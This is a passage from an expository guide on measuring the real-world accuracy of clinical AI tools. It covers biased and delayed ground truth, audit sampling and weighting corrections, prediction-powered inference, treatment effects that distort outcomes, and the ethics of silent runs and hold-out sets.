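An AI's output can also change how many false positives the ground truth contains. *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* compared radiologists reading head scans with and without a tool for detecting bleeding. Their sensitivity was about the same, at 98.9% with the tool and 98.6% without it. Their specificity was 99.3% with the tool and 99.8% without it, so about seven in every thousand patients without a bleed received a false positive when the tool was used, compared with about two when it wasn't. These totals don't show whether the extra errors were on scans that the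 tool had flagged. If they were, a record based on the radiologists' reports would count those flags as correct.

### Checking the labels

Reviewing every case in which the tool and the label disagree, as hospitals using Assess-AI can, works well if their errors are independent, but can make the figures less accurate if they share errors. In the example with independent errors, a flawless review of all the disagreements would bring the apparent sensitivity from 65% to 91%, close to the true 90%. With shared errors, it would bring the figure from 96% to 98%, further from the truth, because the reviewers would never see the 350 healthy patients whom both the tool and the reader called positive, or the 80 cancers that both missed.

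The clinic therefore needs to check a random sample of the agreements too. Among the 1,230 patients whom both the tool and the reader called positive, a sample of 100 would contain about 28 healthy people, so the problem would be obvious. Missed cancers are much harder to find this way. Both cleared 18,100 patients, and a sample of 500 of them would contain only about two of the 80 cancers. The clinic will probably learn more about missed cancers from those that turn up later.

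Reviewers checking the sample can't be swayed by the tool's decision or the original reader's if they are blinded to both. The radiologists in *MSK-LLaVA* agreed with 598 of 600 automatic labels, but they could see the labels as they judged. The task was simple and the labels may well have been that good, but a blinded check would have been more convincing.

*Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* used a stricter design in some respects. The researchers fixed the language model's instructions before testing it on 200 reports they had set aside. Three senior radiologists adjudicated half of these reports. Trainees labeled the other half, and a senior radiologist verified their labels. If the senior radiologist could see the trainees' answers, this check was weaker than a second independent reading.

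Adjudicators can be biased as well. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, an AI tool and the radiologist's report differed on 546 of 650 scans, partly because agreement required the same number, size and location of nodules (small growths). The adjudicating radiologist sided with the original report in all but two of these cases. The tool may have been wrong nearly every time, but the adjudicator might also have favoured the report if they knew it came from a colleague. Two independent reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements, would be a better safeguard, though they would cost more.

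A system biography can include one blinded label with little extra work. If the reader records an opinion before seeing the tool's output, as in entry B-20871, the clinic can score the tool against that opinion. This removes the tool's influence on the reader, but a tumour too faint for either the reader or the tool to detect will still count as a true negative.

### When noticing an illness counts as its start

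For some conditions, the label must also include a time. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, can develop over hours, and hospitals buy software to warn them of it early. But medical records mostly show when somebody noticed the illness or began to treat it, not when it started. A patient might become ill at 2 a.m., with the software raising an alarm at 6 a.m. and a doctor ordering blood cultures at 9 a.m. The alarm would count as three hours early if the label used the time of the doctor's order, even though it came four hours after the illness began.

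*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of an early sepsis model from Epic, an American maker of medical records software. The evaluation measured the model's AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when the evaluators also excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment. The model may have been picking up on the staff's suspicions, but the exclusion also changes which predictions count, so this may not explain the whole drop.

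The effect is sometimes smaller. For a newer version of the model, a similar restriction lowered the AUROC range only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

Yang and colleagues recommend choosing in advance which event will count as recognition, then repeating the analysis with other events. A note of suspicion may come early, but doctors don't always write one. An order for tests has a clear time, though some tests are routine. Antibiotics usually come later, and a diagnostic code may come days after that. Laboratory results can lag too. In acute kidney injury, blood creatinine may rise hours or days after the kidneys begin to fail.

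Yang and colleagues want any claim that software recognised an illness before staff did to rest on a separate judgment of when the illness first became recognisable. Reviewers would see only the information available at each moment, without the software's output or the time at which staff acted. This would be too laborious for every patient, but Yang and colleagues suggest that a sample chosen in advance could be enough. The reviewers would still be estimating when a doctor could have recognised the illness, which may be later than when it began.

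### When the definition changes

Medical definitions change, and a record that runs for years will probably contain labels made under more than one definition. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 cases of a condition, and its tool flagged 900 of them. A new definition then adds 300 milder cases, of which the tool flagged 120. The tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 1,020 / 1,300, or 78%, although neither the tool nor the patients have changed.

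Replacing the language model that reads the reports, or rewording its question, can have the same effect. The hospital should therefore record with each label the version of the definition and, where relevant, of the labelling model and its instructions. Before switching, it can label the same few months of cases both ways to see how much of any jump in the figures comes from the labels. It needs the laboratory values and the text of the reports to do this, because a stored "yes" or "no" isn't enough to work out whether an old case would count under the new definition.

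## Outcomes that arrive late or are never checked

A clinic's AI tool looks better than it is until the clinic learns which cancers the tool missed. Some of these cancers are discovered late, some are diagnosed without the clinic being told, and some are never discovered.

Suppose 50 of the women a clinic screens in January have cancer. The tool flags 40 of them, and biopsies confirm all 40 cases within a week. The other ten women are diagnosed at a rate of one a month, as they develop symptoms.

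| Time since screening | Flagged cancers confirmed | Missed cancers found so far | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 40 | 1 | 98% |
| 3 months | 40 | 3 | 93% |
| 6 months | 40 | 6 | 87% |
| 10 months | 40 | 10 | 80% |

If every month went the same way, a chart drawn in November would show sensitivity rising from 80% for the women screened in January to 98% for those screened in October, even though the tool hadn't changed. Pooling the months reduces the error only slowly, and after two years the overall figure would still be 83%.

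The bias arises because missed cancers take longer to confirm than flagged ones. If both took equally long, the clinic's figure would be out of date but not systematically too high or too low. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) found the same in a simulation where every outcome arrived after a short random wait unrelated to the case. Ignoring the pending cases changed the measured sensitivity by less than one percentage point on average.

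If an AI system keeps learning during the label delay (the time between its output and the arrival of the ground truth), the updated model can make a new prediction for a case whose outcome is still pending. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (Awad and Sengar, 2026) studies this technique, called re-evaluation. The new prediction may be better, and may be useful if there is still time to act on it, but a system biography should still score the original prediction.

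### Allowing for late outcomes

The simplest response is to report only on cases old enough to have an outcome. In November, the clinic would publish January's figure, 80%, and nothing for later months. It has to select cases by their age, not by whether their outcomes are known. If it added October's confirmed cancers because it already had the biopsies, the bias would return.

This approach assumes that nearly all misses surface within the waiting period. It also produces old figures. If the clinic updated the tool in June, it would have no figure for the new version until the following April. The wait is shorter in some fields. Payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before evaluating a fraud model, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026).

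The clinic can get an earlier warning by comparing different months' sensitivity after the same delay. A sensitivity of 98% after one month is too high, but every month's figure should be too high by about the same amount at that point. If October's figure after one month were 91%, the clinic would have reason to investigate, although four early misses instead of one could still be bad luck.

Alternatively, the clinic can use its older records to work out how long missed cancers take to surface. If 10% of them surface within a month, each miss found in the first month stands for ten:

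estimated sensitivity = 40 / (40 + 1 / 0.10) = 40 / 50 = 80%

This gives the right answer nine months earlier, but it depends on very few cases. By chance, no misses or two could easily have surfaced in the first month, making the estimate 100% or 67%. The method also assumes that the pattern of delays stays the same. If longer waits for appointments meant that only 5% of misses surfaced in the first month, the clinic would estimate only about half the true number of misses and overestimate sensitivity.

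Solozobov, who calls this approach outcome-maturity modelling, adds that outcomes that arrive early may not be typical of the rest. In screening, for instance, the first misses to surface might mostly be fast-growing tumours. The older records also can't show how many misses never surface.

### Filling the gaps with probabilities

A clinic can also count pending cases using the model's own probabilities. If the tool clears a woman and gives her a 10% chance of cancer, she counts as 0.1 of a false negative and 0.9 of a true negative until her outcome is known. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) gives the general formulas, which the open-source software NannyML uses:

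- expected true positives = the sum of *p* over flagged cases
- expected false positives = the sum of (1 − *p*) over flagged cases
- expected false negatives = the sum of *p* over cleared cases
- expected true negatives = the sum of (1 − *p*) over cleared cases

Here *p* is the probability that the case is positive. For example, a tool with a threshold of 0.6 might give five cases probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. It flags the first two, so the expected true positives are 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. The expected false negatives are 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. Without checking any of the cases, we can estimate the sensitivity as 1.6 / 2.0, or 80%.

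Prati and de Faria use these fractions as an interim estimate. When an outcome arrives, their software removes the fractions for that case and adds 1 to the correct box of the confusion table. They prove that the remaining error depends on how well calibrated the probabilities are for the cases still without outcomes. Raw scores are often badly calibrated, so Prati and de Faria first adjust them by fitting a curve to cases whose outcomes are known.

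In screening, those known cases would have to be old. Among women the tool cleared last month, the only outcomes known so far are cancers, because it takes years to confirm that a woman was healthy. A curve fitted to these outcomes would imply that every woman the tool clears has cancer.

Prati and de Faria tested their method on two public datasets, one of 284,807 card payments and one of 148,517 network connections. They imitated a system that blocks whatever it flags, as a lender does when it turns down an applicant, by revealing the real outcomes of all the cleared cases but only a random 10% of the flagged ones. This is the reverse of screening, and it makes sensitivity look too low because most of the true positives are missing from the record. The table shows the average error in sensitivity, in percentage points, over 15 runs.

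| Test | Using known outcomes only | Using probabilities for missing outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Card fraud, no delay | −42.6 | −1.0 |
| Card fraud, with delay | −41.6 | −14.0 |
| Network attacks, no delay | −23.5 | −0.4 |
| Network attacks, with delay | −24.8 | −0.4 |

The probabilities removed most of the error in sensitivity but made other figures less accurate. On the network data, precision estimated from known outcomes alone was within about 0.1 points of the true value, because a random tenth of the flagged cases is a fair sample of them. Adding the probabilities made the estimate about nine points too low. In one run, the flagged cases without outcomes had an average attack probability of 86%, but 96% of them were attacks.

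The method also made estimates of sensitivity less accurate in a simulation where every outcome eventually arrived but positives took longer than negatives. Estimates from known outcomes alone were within half a percentage point of the true value on average, while estimates that used the probabilities were 5.5 points too high.

Without recalibration, the precision estimate can be badly wrong. The fraud model's true precision was about 0.7%, because fraud was very rare. Using its raw scores in place of the missing outcomes gave an estimate of about 90%. The model had flagged payments because it gave them high scores, so treating the same scores as the truth made nearly every flag look correct.

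Long delays make the estimate more circular. If the clinic's running figures cover only the last six months and outcomes take a year, every case drops out before its outcome arrives, and the figures are computed entirely from the model's own probabilities.

### Monitoring without any outcomes

Some organisations watch for changes in the inputs and scores while they wait for outcomes. Solozobov tested proxy signals of this kind on 590,540 online transactions from a six-month period, 3.5% of them fraudulent. A simple model trained on the first month scored the transactions from the other five. The proxies tracked the model's uncertainty and the distributions of its scores and of 52 input features.

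Solozobov then altered the data in several ways, making the changes stronger each month. The last column of the table gives the model's F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and is low if either is low.

| Change to the data | Months in which the proxies reacted | F1 in the final month |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.142 |
| Noise in three input features | 5 of 5 | 0.123 |
| Noise in the features, and some labels changed | 5 of 5 | 0.041 |
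| Fraud relabelled as legitimate, inputs untouched | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |

The proxies reacted every month to noise that lowered F1 only slightly. They never reacted to the relabelling that reduced F1 to almost zero, and could not have, because relabelling changes nothing that they measure. The relabelling also made fraud much rarer, which lowers precision by itself, so the experiment mixes concept drift with prevalence drift.

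Noisy inputs would be harder to detect in real use than the perfect detection in this test suggests. Solozobov counted a reaction when the combined signal differed enough from its value for the same month without the noise. A real organisation has no noise-free copy of the month to compare with, and would have to tell harmful changes from ordinary ones.

Better proxies might catch more, but they will always miss some concept drift. For example, pathologists can change their criteria for cancer while the films and the tool's scores stay the same. Any figure calculated only from films and scores, including an estimate based on the tool's probabilities, will then stay the same too. Solozobov therefore recommends checking some real outcomes regularly, at intervals shorter than the longest time the organisation could tolerate an undetected failure.

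### Outcomes that nobody looks for

Waiting doesn't help if nobody will ever check the outcome. As *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains, a court can find out whether a defendant would miss their trial only if a judge releases them beforehand. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, after the title of a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, hiring, credit, child welfare and content moderation.

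The problem is especially difficult for anyone who wants to replace one way of making decisions with another. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for judging the new system were collected under the old one. If judges have always detained a certain kind of defendant, no record can show what would have happened if an AI system had recommended release.

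In screening, most unchecked cases are ones the tool cleared. Suppose a clinic's tool flags 500 of 10,000 cases. Doctors check all 500 and find 300 positive. Of the 9,500 cleared cases, only five are found to be positive in the normal course of events. The tool's sensitivity, calculated from the record, is 300 / 305, or 98%.

The clinic then draws an audit sample. It picks 950 of the 9,500 cleared cases at random, establishes the truth about each one, and finds ten positives. Since it checked a tenth of the cleared cases, it estimates that the tool missed about 100 in total:

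estimated sensitivity = 300 / (300 + 100) = 75%

The estimate of 100 misses covers all the cleared cases, so it already includes the five that came to light on their own. No one had noticed most of the misses.

The estimate is rough because the audit found only ten positives. A standard 95% interval for the number of misses runs from about 48 to 183, which puts sensitivity between 62% and 86%. Auditing four times as many cases would roughly halve the interval's width. If the audit had found no positives, the clinic still couldn't have claimed a sensitivity of 100%. By a common rule of thumb, finding none in 950 is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in 950. That would mean up to about 30 misses among the 9,500, and a sensitivity as low as 91%.

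The interval also depends on the clinic getting a test result for everyone it picks. Suppose that 50 of the 950 people miss their test. If they resemble the rest, their absence hardly affects the estimate. But if all 50 were positive, the audit would have contained 60 positives instead of ten, the estimate would be 600 misses, and sensitivity would be 33%. This extreme is unlikely, but people might stay away for reasons connected with their health, so the clinic should try hard to follow up the last few.

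### Weighting the cases that someone checked

The calculation for the audit is a simple example of inverse-probability weighting. Each case has some probability π of being checked. If someone checks it, the clinic gives it a weight of 1/π, and otherwise a weight of zero. On average, each case therefore contributes:

π × (1/π) + (1 − π) × 0 = 1

The weights of the positive cases that someone checked therefore add up, on average, to the true number of positives. In the example, the clinic checked every flagged case, so these have a weight of 1. It checked one in ten cleared cases, so these have a weight of 10:

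estimated sensitivity = (300 × 1) / (300 × 1 + 10 × 10) = 75%

The same method works if the clinic audits some groups more heavily than others, as long as it knows each case's probability of being audited. In a random audit, the clinic sets these probabilities itself. It should record them in every entry, including those for cases it didn't pick, because staff are unlikely to remember the sampling rates years later.

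In Prati and de Faria's tests on real data, weighting with the exact probabilities gave estimates of sensitivity that were within half a percentage point of the true value on average, even with delays. It also avoided the error in precision that their interim estimate introduced. But they knew the exact probabilities only because they had simulated the audit. In another simulation, positive cases were more likely to be audited than negative ones, and weights that ignored this overestimated sensitivity by about 23 percentage points. In a short simulated stream, the error from weighting also varied more than five times as much from run to run as the error from the interim estimate.

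When doctors decide whom to check, nobody sets the probabilities, so the clinic has to estimate them. Medical statisticians often use a correction named after Begg and Greenes, the researchers who proposed it. It starts from Bayes' theorem:

sensitivity = P(flagged) × P(disease | flagged) / [P(flagged) × P(disease | flagged) + P(cleared) × P(disease | cleared)]

P(disease | flagged) is the probability that a flagged patient has the disease. The clinic knows how many patients the tool flagged and how many it cleared, because it has the tool's output for every patient. It uses the patients who were checked to estimate what share of each group has the disease.

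Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who have a scan.

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Disease found | Estimated disease in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 × 50/75 = 66.7 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 400 × 5/40 = 50 |

Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan's sensitivity is 50 / 55, or 91%, and its specificity is 35 / 60, or 58%. After the correction, sensitivity is 66.7 / 116.7, or 57%, and specificity is 91%. Someone who looked only at the biopsies would have thought the scan was good at finding disease and poor at ruling it out, when the opposite was true. Inverse-probability weighting gives the same answer if the clinic uses the share of patients biopsied in each group as the probability.

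Cronin and Vickers warn that the correction is very unstable when doctors find few missed cases, as is normal in screening. If the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found two cases of disease instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%. It would have been 87% with one case and 100% with none.

Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in published research. A study of a cervical cancer test included 435 women, of whom 122 had the definitive examination. The study found no misses and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Cronin and Vickers calculated that a single miss would have reduced that figure to 70%.

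In simulated screening studies of 5,000 people, with 10% checked and a test whose true AUROC was 0.75, the corrected AUROC was about right on average but mostly ranged from 0.58 to 0.86 in individual studies. The calculated 95% intervals would also have given researchers too much confidence, because they contained the true value only 77% of the time.

### Kinds of case that nobody ever checks

The Begg-Greenes correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, doctors are no more likely to biopsy those who have the disease. This is often untrue, because a doctor who orders a biopsy after a normal scan usually has a reason. If the reason is in the record, the clinic can apply the correction separately to patients with and without that reason. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes this more general version, which assumes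 that any effect of disease on who gets checked comes through the test result and other recorded information.

But suppose doctors ordered all 40 biopsies in the example because they found a lump. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 60 had lumps, and doctors biopsied 40 of those 60 and none of the other 340. The correction gives 60 × 5/40 = 7.5 cases of disease among the patients with lumps. It gives no estimate for the other 340, because the share of biopsied patients with disease in that group is 0/0, which is undefined. Inverse-probability weighting fails too, because their probability of being checked is zero and the weight would be 1/0.

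Software may hide the problem by leaving out the empty group, which would put sensitivity at 66.7 / 74.2, or 90%. If the clinic ignored lumps and pooled the patients again, sensitivity would be back at 57%. The clinic can't tell from the biopsies which figure is closer to the truth, because it biopsied no patients without lumps.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail under selective labels even if the record contains everything that the decision-makers knew. They suggest using experts' consistency to fill in missing outcomes. For example, if doctors almost always decide against a biopsy for a certain kind of patient, the clinic could count those patients as healthy. These labels are correct only if the doctors are right, and an error that all the doctors make would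 become part of the ground truth.

Without an assumption of this kind, the clinic can calculate worst-case bounds on sensitivity by working it out twice, first as if none of the unchecked cases were positive and then as if all of them were. For the 340 patients without lumps, this gives a range of 16% to 90%.

In the earlier example with 10,000 cases, the bounds before the audit are even wider. The tool found 300 positives and was known to have missed five, but nobody had checked the other 9,495 cases it cleared. Sensitivity would be 300 / 305, or 98%, if none of those unchecked cases were positive, and 300 / 9,800, or 3%, if all of them were.

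A weak assumption can narrow the bounds. Suppose doctors found disease in 10% of the flagged cases with the lowest scores. If higher scores generally mean a higher risk, no more than 10% of the cleared cases should be positive. There would then be at most 950 misses, and sensitivity would be at least 300 / 1,250, or 24%. That bound is still too loose to be of much use, whereas the random audit of 950 cases narrowed the range to between 62% and 86%.

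*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes a similar distinction when comparing algorithms with human decision-makers. It gives ranges when the humans may have used information that isn't in the data. It gives single estimates only under the assumptions that recorded information accounts for which cases were checked and that every kind of case had some chance of being checked. An organisation can make both assumptions true by running its own random audit.

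### Getting more from an audit

Most of the cases checked in a random audit are easy ones. In the example, 940 of the 950 people were healthy, and the tool may have been nearly certain about most of them. A clinic can often learn more by checking more of the uncertain cases.

Suppose that 1,500 of the 9,500 cleared cases had scores just below the threshold, and these include 80 of the 100 misses. The clinic audits 500 of these 1,500 cases, so each audited case has a weight of 3. It also audits 400 of the other 8,000, which each have a weight of 20. It would typically find about 27 misses in the first group and one in the second, giving an estimate of 27 × 3 + 1 × 20 = 101 misses. The standard error, a measure of how far such an estimate typically falls from the true number, would be about 23 misses. The simple random audit would have a standard error of about 30 misses, even though it includes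 50 more cases.

If the clinic spent the whole audit on borderline cases, it would never find the 20 misses with low scores, and it would estimate sensitivity at about 79%, which is too high. These may also be the most important misses to find, because they may come from a weakness in the tool that nobody knows about.

*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) presents a method that automates the choice of which cases to check. It estimates an AI system's performance without new labels and calculates the estimate's uncertainty. When the uncertainty passes a limit, the method requests the true labels of the cases that contribute most to it. This could save a clinic a lot of checking, but the uncertainty comes from the method's own model of how the data are changing. If that model is wrong, the cases most in need of a check may not look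 uncertain, so the clinic should also keep auditing a small random sample.

Targeted checks can also help in choosing between two versions of a tool, because cases on which both versions agree don't show which is better. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a few labels to decide when to apply an adjustment to an image classifier. On images not used for that decision, targeted labels improved accuracy by 1.79 percentage points and randomly chosen labels by 0.94.

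If the clinic checks a biased choice of cases, collecting more labels can make it more likely to choose the wrong version. Suppose version A is two percentage points more accurate than version B, but the clinic happens to check kinds of case that favour B by three points. B will then tend to look one point better in the sample. If the difference between the versions varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.3, the clinic will choose the wrong version about 63% of the time with 100 labels and almost every time with 10,000.

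### Combining true labels with predicted ones

A clinic may have a cheap, imperfect label for every case, such as a language model's reading of each patient's later medical notes. Prediction-powered inference combines many labels of this kind with a few true ones. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, uses the true labels to measure how far the predicted labels are off, and then corrects for it. For an average, such as the share of cleared cases that are positive, the estimate is:

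average predicted label over all cases + average of (true label − predicted label) over the audited cases

Suppose the language model labels 120 of the 9,500 cleared cases as positive. In the random audit of 950 cases, it labels 12 as positive, of which nine are among the ten true positives and three are healthy people. That is two too many in a tenth of the cases, which suggests 20 too many overall. The estimate is therefore 120 − 20 = 100 misses, the same as the estimate from the audit alone.

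The predicted labels make the estimate more precise. Using the audit alone, the clinic has to estimate a total from ten positives among 950 cases. With the predicted labels, it only has to estimate how often the language model is wrong, which happened four times. The standard error falls from about 30 misses to about 19. Without the language model, the clinic would need more than twice as many audited cases to get the same precision.

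Bad predictions can make the estimate less precise. If the language model had missed five of the ten positives and wrongly labelled 30 healthy people as positive, the standard error would have been about 56, nearly twice that of the audit alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying the predicted labels by a number λ, chosen from the data. When λ is 1, the formula is the one above, and when λ is 0, the estimate uses only the audit.

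The correction is reliable only if the audited cases are representative of the rest. If the clinic used the patients whose misses happened to be discovered, the language model would probably seem more accurate than it is, because those patients' later notes are likely to mention cancer explicitly. In a targeted audit, the clinic has to weight the corrections by the inverse of each case's probability of being selected.

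The clinic also has to decide how many cases to audit without knowing how good the predictions will be. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives sample-size formulas that match the usual ones when the predictions contain no useful information. It warns against counting predicted labels as true ones when planning a study, because the resulting sample will be too small. A clinic could start with a modest random audit, measure how often the predicted labels are wrong, and use that error rate to set the size of the next audit.

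## When acting on the AI's output changes the outcome

An AI's mark on a mammogram doesn't change whether the woman has cancer. But many AI tools predict future events, such as septic shock or an emergency admission, so that staff can prevent them. When staff succeed, the prediction looks wrong. Checking more cases doesn't correct this, because the records accurately show that the patient stayed well.

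Suppose a hospital's tool flags 1,000 patients as likely to have a dangerous event, and 400 of them would have had it without the warning. Doctors act on the flags and prevent half of those 400 events. The record then contains 200 events among the flagged patients, a precision of 20%, although the flags were correct for 40%.

| Events that treatment prevents among flagged patients | Events left in the record | Apparent precision | Apparent sensitivity |
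|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 40% | 400 / 500 = 80% |
| Half | 200 | 20% | 200 / 300 = 67% |
| Nine in ten | 40 | 4% | 40 / 140 = 29% |

A tool looks less accurate as treatment prevents more of the events it predicted. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, using a published model based on hospital records. They altered the data as if doctors had treated more of the flagged patients and prevented some of their events. As they made treatment more common and more effective, the model's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, much worse than guessing, although its predictions did not change.

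A hospital that took such figures at face value might abandon a tool that was saving lives. Retraining the tool on the record could be worse. In the example, the new version would predict a 20% risk for patients like the flagged ones. If doctors treated only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, they would stop treating this group, and 40% of these patients would have the event.

### Predictions that bring about their own confirmation

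Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. Developers retrain the model on these deaths, and it now predicts that such patients have no chance at all. Even if ECMO improves enough to save some of them, they won't be offered it, so the record will never contain a survivor.

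The usual performance measures may not reveal the harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because the treatment has side effects. The centre uses a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

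Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. When the centre treated everyone, 40 patients with fast-growing tumours and 60 with slow-growing tumours survived for six months. Under the new policy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours still survive, but only 20 with fast-growing tumours do. Twenty more patients die within six months, while the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

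A rising AUROC can also be a good sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a simple case with two groups of patients, in which a rise means harm and a fall means benefit if the hospital used to treat no one and now treats those at high risk, while the reverse is true if it used to treat everyone. They also prove that, in this setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for deciding on treatment, because using it can't have changed any outcomes.

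### The outcome if nobody had acted

To judge the tool's accuracy, the hospital needs to know what would have happened to each patient if nobody had acted on its output. Doctors would still have treated some of these patients, so this is not the same as what would have happened without treatment. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) defines the target as the risk under typical clinical practice without the model. The precision the hospital wants is therefore the share of flagged patients who would have had the event under usual care.

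Nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient if a flag hadn't changed their treatment. The hospital can estimate this for a group of patients by using others as stand-ins, but only if the stand-ins had the same risk, on average, as the patients they represent. If the hospital didn't choose the stand-ins at random, its records must cover everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome. Every kind of patient must also have had some chance of not being treated in response to a flag.

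The hospital also has to know how the tool affects patients. If the hospital records only drug treatment, but nurses also watch flagged patients more closely, it will miss part of the tool's effect. And one patient's flag must not change another patient's outcome, as it could if a flagged patient got the last intensive care bed.

### Running the tool silently

The simplest remedy is to run the tool on real patients for a while before showing anyone its outputs. The hospital stores each output and later compares it with the patient's outcome. The outputs can't affect the outcomes because nobody has seen them.

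*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. For the first six months of 2024, a model predicted how long each child admitted to the heart services would stay. The hospital hid the predictions from clinicians, and the researchers compared them with the actual stays for 1,052 admissions, month by month. If staff had seen a prediction of five days, they might have planned for the child to go home on day five.

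Silent trials are now fairly common. *STEP* (2026), which presents software for running them in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. But Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that hospitals run them in very different ways and have no clear guidelines.

A silent run can also uncover practical problems, such as missing data or predictions that arrive too late. But it can't show how staff will respond to the tool, and its figures start to go out of date once staff can see the outputs. If precision was 40% in the silent run and is 20% a year later, either successful treatment or drift could explain the drop.

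### Withholding outputs at random

The hospital can keep getting undistorted outcomes if it continues to hide the tool's outputs for a randomly chosen group of patients, called a hold-out set. The tool still has to score these patients, and the hospital has to store the scores.

Suppose the hospital holds out 1,000 of its 10,000 patients.

| | Output hidden | Output shown |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 9,000 |
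| Flagged | 100 | 900 |
| Events among flagged patients | 40 | 180 |
| Events among the rest | 10 | 90 |
| Precision | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Patients who had the event | 5% | 3% |

The left-hand column estimates the tool's true precision and sensitivity, because chance alone decided whose output stayed hidden. The bottom row estimates the benefit of using the tool, which is two fewer events per 100 patients. Both estimates are rough. With only 100 hidden flags, a standard 95% interval for precision runs from about 30% to 50%.

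Doctors who have used the tool for months may start to notice the same warning signs themselves and treat held-out patients differently. A hospital can reduce this problem by randomising doctors or whole clinics instead of patients. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, randomised clinicians to test a tool that uses a language model to check their decisions. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda gave a random half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. For the others, it ran the tool in the background and logged the alerts they would have received.

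### Is it ethical to withhold a warning?

In the example, about 20 of the held-out patients have an event that the tool would have helped to prevent. The hospital would be letting this happen to measure its tool, probably without asking the patients. Chislett and colleagues add that the usual justification for a randomised trial is missing. Doctors can randomise patients when experts are unsure which option is better, a state called clinical equipoise. This uncertainty no longer exists once the hospital knows that its tool helps.

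*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) replies that it can be unethical not to have a hold-out set. Its example is a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The score will need updating as the population changes. Without a hold-out set, its developers can either let it go out of date or retrain it on outcomes that aspirin has altered, and in both cases every future patient gets a worse score. Under the paper's assumptions, a hold-out set of the right size makes the total harm grow with the two-thirds power of the population, so eight times as many patients would mean about four times the harm, compared with about eight times if the score had a lasting error.

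This is a good argument for hold-out sets when developers will use the data to update the tool. The argument is weaker if the hospital only wants a more accurate figure for its monthly report.

Chislett and colleagues think that whether a hold-out set of patients, whose scores are hidden from doctors, is ethical depends on the tool. They say it would be defensible for SPARRA, which predicts the risk that a person in Scotland will have an emergency hospital admission in the next year. Family doctors treat the score as one consideration among many and can offer the same care without it, so any harm from hiding it is likely to be small and slow. The Epic sepsis model scores hospital patients every 15 minutes, and a missed warning could kill someone within hours. Chislett and colleagues say a hold-out set there would be a gross violation of research ethics even with consent, which such ill patients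 couldn't properly give anyway.

Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so they are likely to be less representative than a randomly selected group. Holding out whole clinics gives patients at the same clinic the same care, but it makes care depend on where people live.

*Transforming sepsis management* points out that silent running raises a similar objection, because the hospital may have information that could help a patient and not pass it on.

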